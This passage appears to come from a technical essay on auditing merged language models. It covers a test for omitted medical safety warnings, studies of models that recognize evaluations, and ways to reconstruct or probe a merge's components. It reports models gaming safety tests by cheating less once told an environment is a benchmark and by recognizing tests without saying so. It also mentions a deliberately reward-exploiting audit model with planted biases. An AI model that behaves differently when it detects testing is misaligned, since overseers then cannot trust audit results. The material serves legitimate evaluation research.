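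The last test checks whether the merged model leaves out safety warnings, a narrow harm that brevity training could plausibly cause. On 300 medical questions that need a warning, the merged model omits it 9 times, or 3% (95% interval 1.4 to 5.6%). The brevity component alone omits it 30 times and the helpfulness component never does, so the merged model probably inherited a weaker form of the fault. A general test of harmful requests would have missed this fault.

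The evaluator rejects the claim as stated but keeps a narrower one, that the model weighs the two equally on everyday questions and code. The evaluator could also claim that brevity counts about 2.5 times as much in medicine, but that figure came from these results, so it needs testing on new medical pairs.

### Models that recognize a test

All these tests assume that a model behaves during an audit as it does in ordinary use, but that assumption is getting weaker. *EvalDetectBench* reports that frontier models in its 2026 tests could distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use well above chance. Many merges start from open Chinese models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that these models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

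Recognizing a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' safety decisions in evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test did. Stating the correct purpose moved the results substantially in one direction, and stating an incorrect purpose moved them substantially in the other. An auditor should therefore keep the claimed objective out of the prompts and avoid making the conflict between rewards too obvious.

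*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single environment.

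A model may recognize that it is being tested without saying so, so checking whether it mentions being tested isn't enough. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute results on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When asked afterwards, version 4.6 identified evaluations more often than version 4.5 (45.5% of the time versus 12.5%), but it mentioned being tested less often without prompting (2.3% versus 11.0%).

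Reading a model's internals doesn't yet solve the problem either. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it recognized a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They couldn't reliably predict the symbol from the model's activations using simple classifiers, activation oracles or a tool that translates activations into likely words. When told that it was the kind of model that uses the symbol, the model added it to more than 99% of answers on two standard question-answering benchmarks, but to only 15% of answers to real users' messages. An audit of short, exam-like questions may therefore be especially easy for a model to recognize.

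Merging probably won't remove a model's ability to tell test prompts from real ones, though no study here tested this on merges. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found an internal distinction between the two kinds of prompt in all six open models they studied. In the Olmo models, it was present before fine-tuning. Components with the same reference model may therefore share the distinction, and behaviours that all components share usually survive merging.

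The best available check is to run the same conflicts in several settings. The evaluator can place them in both realistic conversations and obvious tests, then fit the reward weights separately for each setting. If brevity has the claimed weight in the tests but twice that weight in the conversations, the claim fails in the setting that matters. If the weights agree, the result is reassuring but not conclusive, because the model may have recognized both settings as tests.

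### Evaluators without the components

An evaluator who has the merged weights but not the recipe can try to reconstruct it. Bin Adil and Aamir's method needs a list of candidate components, and an incomplete list gives misleading results. For one model, leaving out its true parent resulted in a weight of 0.44 for a more distant ancestor. The method also can't reliably separate two nearly identical components. If the reconstruction succeeds and the components are public, the evaluator can run most of the tests above.

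If the components remain unknown, the evaluator can still compare the merge with its reference model. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for tokens that a fine-tuned model favours more than its base model does. In an open copy of the reward-exploiting model from the 2025 blind audit, it found tokens linked to at least a third of the 52 planted biases, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. The evaluator can use such words to form hypotheses, then test them using prompts with conflicting rewards. The evaluator can also infer a reward from the merge's outputs, retrain the reference model on it, and check whether the same behaviour appears.

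An evaluator who can only send prompts can verify much less. Conflict prompts can still refute a claim about the model's choices, and tests for narrow harms still work if the evaluator guesses the right subjects. But the evaluator can't remove components or, without the reference model, tell which preferences came from fine-tuning or merging. The developer could help by offering versions with one component removed, or with different mixing weights, through the same interface and under random labels. The evaluator would predict how each version should behave and learn which version was which only after submitting the results. This would test the claim without revealing the components' weights, but the evaluator would have to trust the developer to supply the right versions.
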